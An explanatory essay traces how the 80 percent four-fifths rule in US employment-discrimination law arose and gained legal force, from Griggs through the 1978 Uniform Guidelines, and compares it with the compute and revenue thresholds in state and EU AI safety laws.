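# How numeric evaluation thresholds become legal standards: the four-fifths rule and AI capability thresholds

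## What a numeric threshold is and how it gains legal force

A numeric threshold is a number that changes what someone must do or prove once a measurement crosses it. Speed limits and blood-alcohol limits are familiar examples, and similar thresholds apply to hiring and artificial intelligence. Since 1978, US federal agencies have generally treated it as evidence of exclusion when an employer selects applicants from one group at less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. That figure began as a working guide, and its legal weight was still in dispute when the federal government moved to withdraw it in 2026. The AI threshold is already in statute in three US states, which have passed laws since 2025 covering models that took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train.

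The 80 percent threshold, or four-fifths rule, appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of an employer that selects 67 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants. The impact ratio is 67/90, or 74 percent, which is evidence of adverse impact under the Guidelines because it is below 80 percent.

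Adverse impact matters because of the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group is unlawful unless the employer can justify it, whatever the employer intended. A case has three steps. The plaintiff first makes a prima facie case, usually by using statistics to show that a particular practice screens out the group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For a test, this requires validation, which means gathering evidence that the test measures or predicts job performance. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would meet its needs, though very few cases succeed this way, according to Raghavan and Kim. The four-fifths rule bears only on the first step, so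 a ratio of 74 percent does not establish discrimination, though the employer may then have to justify the practice.

The corresponding number for AI is a compute threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state's act in a public database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. Its developer must publish a transparency report on release and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

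That framework includes the developer's capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed, such as the ability to give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. It is usually described in words rather than as a number, and the developer runs capability evaluations to judge whether a model has reached it. California requires large developers to define these thresholds but lets them decide where to set them. So compute determines who must have a framework, and the developer's own thresholds determine when stronger safeguards begin. As in hiring, a simple count comes before a more demanding inquiry. But an impact ratio measures a result, after an employer has already turned people away, while training compute is an input that a developer can know before anyone has found out what the model can do.

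### What crossing the line does

The most obvious effect of a threshold is to impose a duty. California requires a transparency report from any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the definition doesn't let a developer avoid this duty by arguing that its model is harmless.

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower number, 10^25, to shift the burden of proof to the provider. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 51* presumes that a model above the line has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are insufficient, the model stays in that class. The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence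 is inconclusive, so the shift matters most when evidence is limited, as it often is about what a new model might do.

A safe harbour protects anyone who meets a set condition. The guidelines from the EEOC and its partner agencies contain one, the "bottom line" provision. If an employer's whole selection process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually neither ask the employer to validate the separate parts nor take action over any of them. A written test that failed most Black applicants could therefore escape federal scrutiny if later stages evened out the overall selection rates. This provision covers only the agencies' own actions, but a stronger kind of safe harbour blocks liability altogether. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have freed developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly,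 so long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This bill was separate from the AI law that Illinois enacted that year.

Who is harmed by a badly set threshold depends on its legal function. If a threshold that triggers a duty is too low, makers of harmless models do needless paperwork. If a presumption covers the wrong model, the provider can correct the mistake but has to argue the case. A safe harbour that is too generous harms third parties, who may never learn that they lost anything. The four-fifths rule serves two of these functions, since the agencies generally treat a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact and a ratio above it as a reason to focus their attention elsewhere.

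### Rules and standards

Legal writers call a speed limit of 65 miles an hour a rule and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis that is a common starting point on the subject, distinguishes the two by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore usually takes more work to make, because somebody has to determine the right speed in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because every driver must guess what a judge will find reasonable and every judge must decide it.

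A fixed number is therefore useful when a great many people face the same question repeatedly, as American employers roughly do when sorting job applicants. Its usefulness is less obvious for frontier AI, where far fewer developers are involved and a regulator could in principle look at each model, so the case for a number there needs a different basis. California's act suggests one by directing the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it (AGORA's copy lists all three). A test of "dangerous capability" would do badly on all three criteria.

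A fixed numeric threshold catches some cases it should miss and misses some it should catch, faults that lawyers call over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Raghavan and Kim compare two employers. One hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 75 percent, and fails the four-fifths rule. The other hires 90 percent and 73 percent, a ratio of 81 percent, and passes. If a thousand people from each group applied to each employer, the gap would be 5 jobs at the first and 170 at the second. Raghavan and Kim do not insist that the second employer is the worse offender, since that would depend on the job and the hiring procedure as well as the ratio.

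Fixing the number in advance accounts for less of this bluntness than one might think. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) distinguishes when a law gets its content from how finely it separates cases. A rule set in advance can be as detailed as its drafters choose to make it. The four-fifths rule, for example, has qualifications. A smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. These qualifications add a standard, applied case by case, to the numeric rule. The EU's presumption is similar in that it has a procedure for rebuttal, but the compute definition in the state laws has no such qualification.

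Kaplow argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a law's content when they can easily work out how it applies to what they are planning. But someone who knows exactly where a threshold lies can also stop just short of it. Companies can exploit standards too, since they know their own costs better than a regulator does and can argue that a precaution would have been unreasonably expensive, but a fixed threshold lets them plan their avoidance with more confidence.

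### Where legal force comes from

The legal force of a numeric threshold depends on who issued it. A recommendation from a professional, such as a psychologist or lawyer, has the least weight. It obliges nobody, though a court may hear it as evidence of good practice. An agency guideline carries more weight. In it, the agency explains how it reads the law and when it is likely to investigate or sue, and a judge may find the guideline persuasive or set it aside. A regulation has the force of law if the legislature gave the agency power to make it, but a statute prevails over any regulation that conflicts with it. Court precedent is harder to rank because a court cannot rewrite a statute, yet its reading of the statute binds the courts below it until a higher court disagrees or the legislature amends the text.

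The Uniform Guidelines are published and numbered like regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, but Congress never gave the EEOC power to make binding substantive rules under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. In July 2026, the National Law Review described the EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines' interpretive portions and quoted the agency's statement that this "would not impact other agencies' interpretation and application" of the text. Because four agencies adopted the guidelines together, the other three can keep using them after one drops them.

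Hardening is the process by which a number offered as a working guide comes to decide legal duties or the outcome of cases. It can happen through agency adoption, when an agency turns a committee's figure into an official guideline. It can also happen through judicial deference, when a court that must decide how large a disparity is large enough borrows the agency's figure, and later courts cite that decision. Raghavan and Kim judge that the four-fifths rule gained little legal force through judicial deference. They call it "not a legal rule" and add that it never was one. Courts have accepted ratios below 80 percent as a prima facie case, but not always, and a ratio above 80 percent does not automatically clear an employer.

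A legislature can write a number into a statute, and other legislatures can copy it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard. Shared thresholds make compliance easier for companies that operate in many states. But the agreement among these three states is weak evidence that the numbers are right, since nothing suggests that each state derived them independently.

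A statute can also give legal force to a document outside it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, state officials designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions. A developer that declares it will follow one of these counts as complying with the act to the extent that it meets the document's standards, and violates the act if it fails to meet them. Federal guidance that is otherwise nonbinding could therefore bind that developer. The New York State Senate's text similarly gives force to a company's own commitments by letting the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation when a large developer fails to comply with its own safety framework.

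A threshold can also govern much behaviour without any official adopting it, even if it remains a rule of thumb in legal doctrine. Raghavan and Kim describe how makers of hiring software cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance, and how some auditors also use it because auditing standards are not settled. A buyer can write the same figure into a contract. Because validation and defending a lawsuit are both expensive, cautious lawyers habitually tell clients to keep the ratio above 80 percent, and clients do, whatever the courts have held.

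### Arbitrariness, gaming and rigidity

Critics of numeric thresholds tend to run three complaints together. They need separate definitions, because different evidence bears on each.

A threshold is arbitrary to the extent that the reasons for choosing it would have supported a noticeably different number equally well. One can test for this by checking whether the record gives a reason for choosing 80 percent over 75 or 85, or 10^26 operations over 10^25. Some arbitrariness is unavoidable because a line has to fall somewhere, and an arbitrary line may still be better than none. The record can also show that a number was changed through bargaining. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that narrowed the state's AI bill "to address opposition concerns". The increase may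 have been politically sensible, but opposition to a bill is not evidence about which companies' models are dangerous.

Gaming is conduct that moves a measurement to the favourable side of a threshold without a matching change in what the measurement stands for. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An employer that raises its ratio by dropping a useless test and hiring more fairly is not gaming, because the law intended that response. Telling the two apart requires a second measure of the underlying quality, to see whether it moved as well. Raghavan and Kim describe developers of hiring software who test a model for group differences, remove the data that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. The firms call this a good-faith effort, and it may be one. But a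 developer can also choose a cut-off score at which two groups pass at equal rates while one group still ranks well below the other. If recruiters then work down the ranking, the ratio improves without improving the lower-ranked group's prospects.

A threshold is rigid if its number stays the same after the conditions that supported it have changed. The four-fifths wording of 1978 was still in the 2024 edition of the federal code, but that shows rigidity only if something relevant changed in between, such as the science of testing or the way employers hire. To assess rigidity, we need to know how long any revision lagged behind such a change and who had the power to revise. The AI laws differ sharply on who has that power. The European Commission must amend the EU's threshold by delegated act, without a new statute, when technical progress makes that necessary. California's Department of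 Technology will review the state's definitions every year from 2027 but can only send recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust one of the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Removing it made the law less able to keep pace with the technology, but it gave developers a number that no official can change on short notice.

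## 1964–1976: Employment tests reach the Supreme Court

Before any agency could ask how large a gap in selection rates should count against an employer, American law had to settle whether an unintended gap counted at all. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, left this unclear. It forbids discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but section 703(h) lets employers act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test" that is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate".

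John Tower, a Republican senator from Texas, proposed the testing clause during the Senate debate. *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (Garrow, 2014) stresses how much room the clause left for judges. The word "used" is the hardest to interpret. Since "intended" already covers an employer that picks a test to keep Black workers out, "used" may extend to a test that merely has that effect. But "used" may also imply intent, because people who use a thing to do something usually mean to do it. The phrase "professionally developed" is no clearer, because a professional can write a good test that is unrelated to the job.

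Congress created the EEOC to administer Title VII but gave it few of the powers it needed. The agency could investigate complaints and try to settle them by persuasion, but it could not sue until 1972. It also could not make binding rules, so it published its interpretations of the act. Their one definite legal effect under Title VII was to protect employers that relied on them in good faith.

### The guidelines of 1966 and 1970

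The EEOC's staff soon noticed that many employers used tests that excluded minority workers and served no evident business need. Patrick Patterson, a lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, describes this history in a chapter of Gifford (1989), *Test Policy and the Politics of Opportunity Allocation*. At first the agency's conciliators argued against the tests with one employer at a time, which left the impression that each conciliator was pressing a personal opinion. The Commission wanted an official position, so it consulted a panel of psychologists. That August, it published an eight-page pamphlet, *Guidelines on employment testing procedures* (1966).

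In its 1966 guidelines, the EEOC interpreted "professionally developed ability test" to mean one that "fairly measures the knowledge or skills required by the particular job", so a test publisher's credentials were not enough to qualify a test. The agency also endorsed the test-validation standards that the American Psychological Association and two other professional bodies had adopted earlier that year. By 1968 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a separate federal body, was citing the guidelines and warning that poor testing could exclude people as effectively as a "white only" sign.

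The 1966 text appeared to require every test to be job-related, regardless of who passed it. In 1970 the EEOC replaced it with a longer version that required employers to justify a test only if it adversely affected a protected group's opportunities. Justifying a test became harder, since the employer had to validate it, show that it had "a high degree of utility" and demonstrate that no suitable alternative was available. The EEOC also widened the definition of "test" to include scored interviews, application forms and educational requirements. It did not specify how large a difference would count as adverse.

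The new guidelines appeared on August 1, 1970, weeks after the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about what Title VII required of employment tests.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Thirteen Black laborers at a Duke Power plant in North Carolina brought that case in 1966. Before Title VII, the company had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers. Since 1955, it had also required a high school diploma for jobs above laborer. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it extended this requirement to laborers who wanted to transfer to a higher post and introduced two tests. These were the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which is supposed to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The company set the pass marks at the national medians. It had not studied whether the tests or the diploma predicted performance in its jobs, and a vice president testified that the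 company simply thought they would improve the workforce.

The Court cited two comparisons to show that Black applicants were less likely to meet these requirements than white applicants. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12 percent of Black men. In an earlier EEOC case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. The Black rate was about 35 percent of the white rate in the first comparison and 10 percent in the second. Neither comparison involved Duke Power's own applicants, which would matter in a closer case, but the gaps were so wide that the Court did not need to decide how large a gap was lawful.

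The trial judge found the requirements reasonable, and a federal appeals court upheld them two to one. Judge Simon Sobeloff, dissenting, argued that a practice that excludes Black workers must end unless it serves a legitimate business need. Chief Justice Warren Burger called the case "difficult and close" in the justices' private conference, according to Garrow, but his opinion for a unanimous Court in March 1971 largely followed Sobeloff. It held that an employer whose practice excludes Black workers must show that the practice has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question", and that good intentions are no defence. Employers could keep testing, but a test had to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

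The Court still had to explain why section 703(h) did not protect Duke Power's tests, even though professionals had developed them. It relied on the EEOC's guidelines, which it said were "entitled to great deference" as the enforcing agency's interpretation of the act. The Court treated the guidelines "as expressing the will of Congress" because it had found that the act and its legislative history supported the agency's reading.

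### The dispute over Griggs

Michael Evans Gold argued in a 1985 article, "Griggs' Folly", that the Court had misread Congress and that the legislative history shows the 1964 act prohibited only intentional discrimination. Patterson replies, in Gifford's volume, that the 1964 record was inconclusive and that Congress removed any doubt in 1972, when it amended Title VII to let the EEOC sue private employers and to cover public employers. Committees of both houses cited Griggs with approval in their reports on that bill.

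Patterson overstates this by calling it an unequivocal ratification. A committee report is not a statute, and Congress did not write disparate impact into the text until 1991. The legislators of 1972 also could not settle what those of 1964 had meant. But they knew about Griggs when they amended the act, and they did not override it. It is therefore hard to argue that judges and officials kept the doctrine in place against Congress's wishes.

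Other critics have focused on the facts of the case. Duke Power had a history of discrimination and added its tests on the day the law took effect, so a court might well have inferred a discriminatory motive and decided the case on that narrower ground. Donald Horowitz, whom Garrow quotes, complained that the Court had instead settled the law of aptitude testing for all employers in a case whose facts gave particular reason to suspect Duke Power.

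The law professor Gail Heriot argues that the doctrine is too broad. Nearly every job requirement disadvantages some racial, ethnic, religious or sex group, so in Heriot's view Griggs makes almost every hiring practice presumptively illegal and lets the EEOC choose whom to pursue. A numeric cut-off partly answers this objection because employers don't have to justify small differences, but only if the EEOC and the courts treat the number as a limit on themselves.

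*The Bottom Line Concept in Equal Employment Opportunity Law* (Blumrosen, 1980) defends the decision. Alfred Blumrosen had been the EEOC's first chief of conciliations, so this is a participant's account. He argues that Congress wanted to open jobs to people whom employers had shut out, and that a law against bad motives could not do this because motives were virtually impossible to prove. He adds that requiring only equal treatment would not have been enough either, because an employer could apply the same diploma rule to everyone and so carry the inequality of segregated schools into the workplace.

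Blumrosen also cites gains in the textile industry, where Black workers' share of jobs rose from 7.9 percent in 1966 to 23.4 percent in 1978, and their share of white-collar jobs rose from 1.0 to 5.5 percent. These figures do not isolate the effect of Griggs, because employers were abandoning open segregation in the same years and a separate executive order required government contractors to take affirmative action. Blumrosen credits enforcement of both the order and Title VII, and acknowledges that the racial gaps in unemployment and family income had hardly changed.

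### Albemarle's validation study

*Griggs* required tests to be related to the job but did not explain how an employer could prove that they were. The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a case about a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. Until 1964, the mill had reserved its skilled lines of progression (series of jobs that workers moved up through as they gained skill) for white workers. To enter those lines, applicants had to score at least 100 on the Beta Examination, a nonverbal intelligence test, and at least 18 on the Wonderlic test.

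The Wonderlic pass mark of 18 had little basis. A mill official had used the test elsewhere and adopted the national norm for skilled jobs, partly because a local study would have been expensive. Few Black workers who sought transfers passed both tests. White workers already in the skilled lines did not have to take them, and when some took them for the company's study, the lowest Wonderlic score was 8. The company lowered the pass mark to 17 during the litigation.

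The study began four months before trial. Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill, designed the study and left plant officials to run it unsupervised. They tested 105 current employees, four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs, mostly near the top of the skilled lines. Two supervisors, who did not know the scores, ranked each worker against the others in the same group. The psychologist then used the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely scores and rankings agreed. A result counted as statistically significant if chance alone would produce it at most 5% of the time.

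Beta scores were significantly related to the rankings in three of the ten groups, and in two groups neither version of the Wonderlic was significantly related to them. The two versions were supposed to be interchangeable, but among six woodyard workers, one version's correlation with the rankings was −0.25 and the other's was 1.00. The trial judge nevertheless found that the company had proved its tests job-related. The appeals court reversed, giving the EEOC's guidelines great deference. The *Brief for the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* supported that approach before the Supreme Court.

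Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, compared the study with the guidelines and found four defects. The first was that its results were uneven across jobs. The guidelines allowed an employer to use a test for jobs it had not studied only if there were "no significant differences" between those jobs and the ones it had studied. Albemarle had grouped jobs by their position on the job ladder and never analyzed the skills they required, so it had no basis for claiming they were alike. If anything, the uneven correlations suggested that they differed.

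The supervisors' rankings were the second defect. The guidelines allowed such rankings but required employers to describe the work behavior they were judging and to watch for bias. Albemarle had asked its supervisors only which employees "did a better job than the person they were rating against", even when the two held different jobs. One supervisor might have valued speed and another reliability, and the company could not show what a high ranking meant.

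The third defect was that the study concentrated on senior jobs, while the company used the tests to select people for entry-level jobs. The guidelines permitted this if most new employees would probably reach the higher level within a reasonable time. The trial court had made no findings on how quickly employees were promoted or whether they could learn the necessary skills on the job.

Finally, the workers in the study were experienced and almost all white, whereas applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white. The guidelines called for separate results for minority and nonminority workers wherever technically feasible. The Court accepted that separate results were probably not feasible for the senior jobs, because the mill's discrimination had kept Black workers out of them. But the guidelines treated a study without minority workers as provisional, so the company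 would still have to produce the separate results when it could.

In a footnote, the Court noted that plant officials had run the study without neutral oversight shortly before trial, and said courts should examine evidence "so closely controlled by an interested party" with great care. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide on a remedy instead of banning the tests outright, partly because the standard of proof had been unclear until then.

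### How advice became a yardstick

In Albemarle, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that the guidelines were not regulations issued through formal procedures, but it still repeated the phrase "great deference" from Griggs. The Court had first applied that phrase to the EEOC's interpretation of words in the statute, and now applied it to guidance on how to design a validation study, which Title VII does not address.

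Burger, who had written Griggs, objected to what he called the majority's "wooden application" of the guidelines and argued that they deserved only the weight of other sound expert testimony. Under his approach, the trial judge would hear experts from both sides and decide whether a study was adequate, and an appeals court would overturn that finding only if it was clearly wrong. The trial judge in Albemarle had believed the company's experts. Under the majority's approach, higher courts could compare the study with the guidelines' text and reach their own conclusion.

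The majority's reliance on the EEOC's guidelines is easy to understand. Few judges could tell unaided whether a phi coefficient from six woodyard workers proved anything, and appeals courts had already disagreed about what employers must show. The guidelines were detailed, drew on the psychologists' own professional standards and came from the agency that enforced the act. The Labor Department's guidelines for federal contractors were very similar, and the company offered no alternative of comparable standing. The ruling hardened the EEOC's guidelines without changing their formal status.

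Courts may face the same need in New York, where the new AI law holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. If a framework promises adequate capability evaluations, a judge may have to decide what "adequate" means. The judge could then give legal weight to technical guidance written for another purpose, simply because it is available.

Albemarle is weaker evidence of how strictly courts would treat a competent study, because the company's vague rankings and tiny samples would have troubled most statisticians even without the guidelines. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the company had not proved its case but worried about how the guidelines would affect other employers. He pointed out that they had never gone through adversary comment and that people disputed the theories behind them. Burger gave the example of the American Psychological Association, which had questioned the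 requirement for separate validation by race.

Blackmun feared that rigid enforcement would force employers to choose between "an impossibly expensive and complex validation study" and "a subjective quota system". He thought this would be a real loss because a fair test measures every applicant on the same scale. The incentive he described came from the structure the EEOC had adopted in 1970, which required employers to justify a test only if it had an adverse impact. An employer could therefore avoid validating a test by evening out its hiring numbers. Doing so would gain it nothing if every test had to be job-related, as the 1966 guidelines seemed to require. Blackmun offered no evidence that employers were doing this, but the Supreme Court repeated his concern in 1989 in Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio.

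### Washington v. Davis

A year after *Albemarle*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) how far the doctrine reached beyond Title VII. Two rejected Black applicants to the District of Columbia police had challenged Test 21, a written test of verbal skill, under the Constitution. The appeals court had applied the *Griggs* standard to their claim.

The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a racially unequal effect does not violate the Constitution without a discriminatory purpose, although a court may infer that purpose from all the facts, including the effect. The Court said that Title VII involves "a more probing judicial review" and left any extension of its standard to legislators. Because disparate impact in employment therefore rests on a statute, Congress could narrow or abolish it by ordinary legislation, which it could not do to a constitutional right.

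The Court also held that Test 21 would satisfy standards like those of Title VII because scores were related to performance in police training. It did not require proof that they predicted performance as a police officer. This was much more lenient than Albemarle, though another agency's text supported it. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the majority had relied on testing instructions from the Civil Service Commission, which ran federal hiring, and on the current views of its commissioners, who were parties to the case. Judges now had two federal standards for validation, which could lead to different results. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 were written partly to remove that conflict.

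## 1971–1978: How 80 percent was chosen and written into federal guidelines

By 1975, courts agreed that an employer had to justify a test that excluded Black applicants at what *Griggs* called a "substantially higher rate", but they disagreed on how large the difference had to be. Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results that year on similar disparities. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad*, the Eighth Circuit found an adverse effect where a bar on hiring people with criminal convictions excluded 5.3 percent of Black applicants and 2.23 percent of white applicants. In *Taylor v. Safeway Stores*, the Tenth Circuit compared rates of 4.27 and 2.01 percent and found the difference too small for a prima facie case. California had already published a numerical threshold, but the EEOC's 1970 guidelines gave none, so an employer deciding whether to pay for a validation study could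 not tell from them whether its disparity was large enough to require one.

### The California committee

In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, the state's counterpart to the EEOC, set up a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing to update its rules on employee selection. The committee had 32 members, according to Wikipedia's *Disparate impact*. The Commission published the resulting guidelines in October 1972, and Thomas's *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* identifies them as the first government document to apply the 80 percent figure to disparate impact.

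Most California employers already had to follow two similar sets of federal guidelines, from the EEOC and the Labor Department, and the committee did not want to burden them with a third. It kept the federal wording and added notes on how California would interpret it. One note introduced the 80 percent figure to explain how large an adverse effect had to be before it counted as discrimination, which the federal agencies had left undefined.

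Under California's definition, adverse effect required a difference in rejection rates between a protected group and all other applicants that was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. If the group's acceptance rate was at least 80 percent of the rate for the other applicants, adverse effect was "not present by definition", even if the difference was significant. The 80 percent figure was thus originally a safe harbour for employers, and a ratio below it was not enough to establish adverse effect.

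The definition does not explain why the committee chose 80 percent. One account describes the figure as a compromise between members who wanted 70 percent and members who wanted 90. This is plausible but unconfirmed without a statement from someone who was there, and neither Wikipedia nor Thomas mentions it when tracing the rule to the committee. Wikipedia calls the figure "arbitrarily set" but also gives no evidence of how the committee reached it.

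*Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports that the committee proposed the rule because many of the people who enforced employment law might not be able to use statistical tests. Yet the 1972 definition required a statistical test. The two are compatible if the committee meant the ratio as a first screen, so that an official who could not test for significance could still divide one selection rate by another and clear any employer at 80 percent or above. This would explain why the committee wanted a simple ratio, but not why it chose 80 percent, since three-quarters would have been just as easy to use.

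On this evidence, the choice of 80 looks arbitrary in the sense defined earlier. It would still look arbitrary if the compromise story were true, because that story does not explain the choice of 70 and 90.

### The rival guidelines of 1976

The Labor Department was the first federal agency to take up California's rule. Its Office of Federal Contract Compliance, which enforced equal opportunity rules for government contractors, endorsed the 80 percent figure in a memorandum in July 1974. Congress had created a coordinating council in 1972 to end inconsistencies among the agencies that enforced employment discrimination law, and the council had been drafting a single set of guidelines on employee selection since early 1973.

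*Employment Testing and the Federal Executive Agency Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Nugent, 1977) describes how the project broke down. After three years and several drafts, the council published a version for comment in July 1976, and the EEOC dissented. On November 23 the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted the new guidelines without the EEOC. The next day the EEOC republished its own 1970 guidelines.

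The agencies disagreed mainly about how hard it should be for employers to justify a test. The EEOC wanted employers to show that no less exclusionary alternative was available, and it preferred studies that compared test scores with job performance. The other agencies dropped the requirement to rule out alternatives and gave employers more choice of validation method. Their guidelines also defined adverse impact by the four-fifths ratio, while the EEOC's guidelines still did not define it. Nugent, who considered the new guidelines a retreat from equal opportunity, notes that courts had interpreted adverse impact broadly and so had considerable flexibility in deciding when an employer must justify a test. The EEOC, now the agency most closely associated with the four-fifths rule, opposed the first federal guidelines to contain it.

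The rule had also changed since 1972. California had required both a ratio below 80 percent and a statistically significant difference. Under the three agencies' guidelines, a ratio below 80 percent was enough to count as adverse impact. A smaller difference could also count if it was statistically and practically significant, so employers above 80 percent no longer had a safe harbour. The agencies also compared each group with the group that had the highest selection rate, whereas California had compared it with all other applicants combined. This could lower an employer's ratio but never raise it.

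The 80 percent figure stayed the same while its legal function changed. New York and Illinois kept both the numbers and their legal function when they borrowed California's AI thresholds about half a century later.

The split of 1976 left many employers with two sets of rules. A private company with a federal contract had to satisfy the Labor Department as a contractor and the EEOC as an employer under Title VII. Courts also had to choose between the two sets. In January 1977, a federal judge in Alabama relied freely on the new guidelines in a Title VII case, *United States v. Jefferson County*, but noted where they conflicted with the EEOC's.

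The Carter administration, which took office that month, pressed the agencies to settle their differences. They reached an initial agreement in early autumn, published a draft on December 30, 1977, and received comments from more than 200 organizations and individuals. They held a public hearing in April 1978 and adopted the final text, the Uniform Guidelines, on August 25. The Uniform Guidelines kept the four-fifths figure and the choice of validation methods from the three agencies' version, but told employers to investigate less exclusionary alternatives as part of any validation study, a milder form of what the EEOC had wanted.

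### A rule of thumb for enforcement

The introduction to the guidelines, published in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, calls the figure a "rule of thumb" and says it is not a legal definition of discrimination. The figure was meant "to keep the attention of enforcement agencies on serious discrepancies" in hiring, promotion and other decisions. The agencies had limited staff and wanted to focus on employers whose practices excluded people. Courts had given them little help. Even in 1980, Blumrosen, who had advised the EEOC on the guidelines, wrote that courts had not clearly defined adverse impact in statistical terms.

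These are good reasons for having a simple figure, but they do not favour 80 over any nearby number. Roth and colleagues report that the EEOC adopted the rule without any formal analysis or simulation of how it would behave. Skipping that work is easier to defend when a rule guides how investigators spend their time, where a mistake might mean opening the wrong file, than when it decides what employers must prove.

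### The calculation

The rule appears in section 4D of the guidelines. Its first sentence describes how federal enforcement agencies "will generally" treat ratios above and below 80 percent, and does not mention courts.

In March 1979 the agencies, now joined by the Treasury Department, published further guidance, the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). In its main example, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio is 30/60, or 0.50, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

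To reach 0.80 while still hiring 48 white applicants, the employer would need to hire 48 percent of its Black applicants (0.80 × 60 percent). That is 19.2 of 40, so it would need to hire at least 20.

| Black applicants hired (of 40) | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30% | 0.50 |
| 19 | 47.5% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.83 |
| 24 | 60% | 1.00 |

Equal hiring rates would require 24 Black hires, so an employer can pass with four fewer. If it has only 60 jobs to fill, each additional Black hire also means one fewer white hire, so 18 Black and 42 white hires are enough to pass. The employer could also reach exactly 0.80 by cutting white hires from 48 to 30 and hiring no more Black applicants than before, because the ratio compares the groups' hiring rates, not the total number of people hired.

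The change from California's definition matters in close cases. With 19 Black hires, the ratio is 0.79, but on a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. Because the difference is not statistically significant, California's 1972 definition would have cleared this employer, but under the first sentence of section 4D the same result is evidence of adverse impact.

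The agencies' choice to compare selection rates also matters, because when an employer accepts nearly everyone, a large difference in rejection rates barely affects the ratio of selection rates. In *Green*, the railroad's bar on applicants with convictions excluded Black applicants at more than twice the white rate, and the court found an adverse effect. But 94.7 percent of Black applicants and 97.8 percent of white applicants were not excluded, so the impact ratio was 0.97.

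The 1979 guidance also applies the rule to more than two groups. If an employer hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants, the last three rates are 85, 80 and 75 percent of the white rate, and only the American Indian rate indicates adverse impact. A ratio of exactly 80 percent therefore passes, which section 4D's wording leaves open. Employers did not have to make the annual calculation for groups that were less than 2 percent of both the local labor force and their own workforce.

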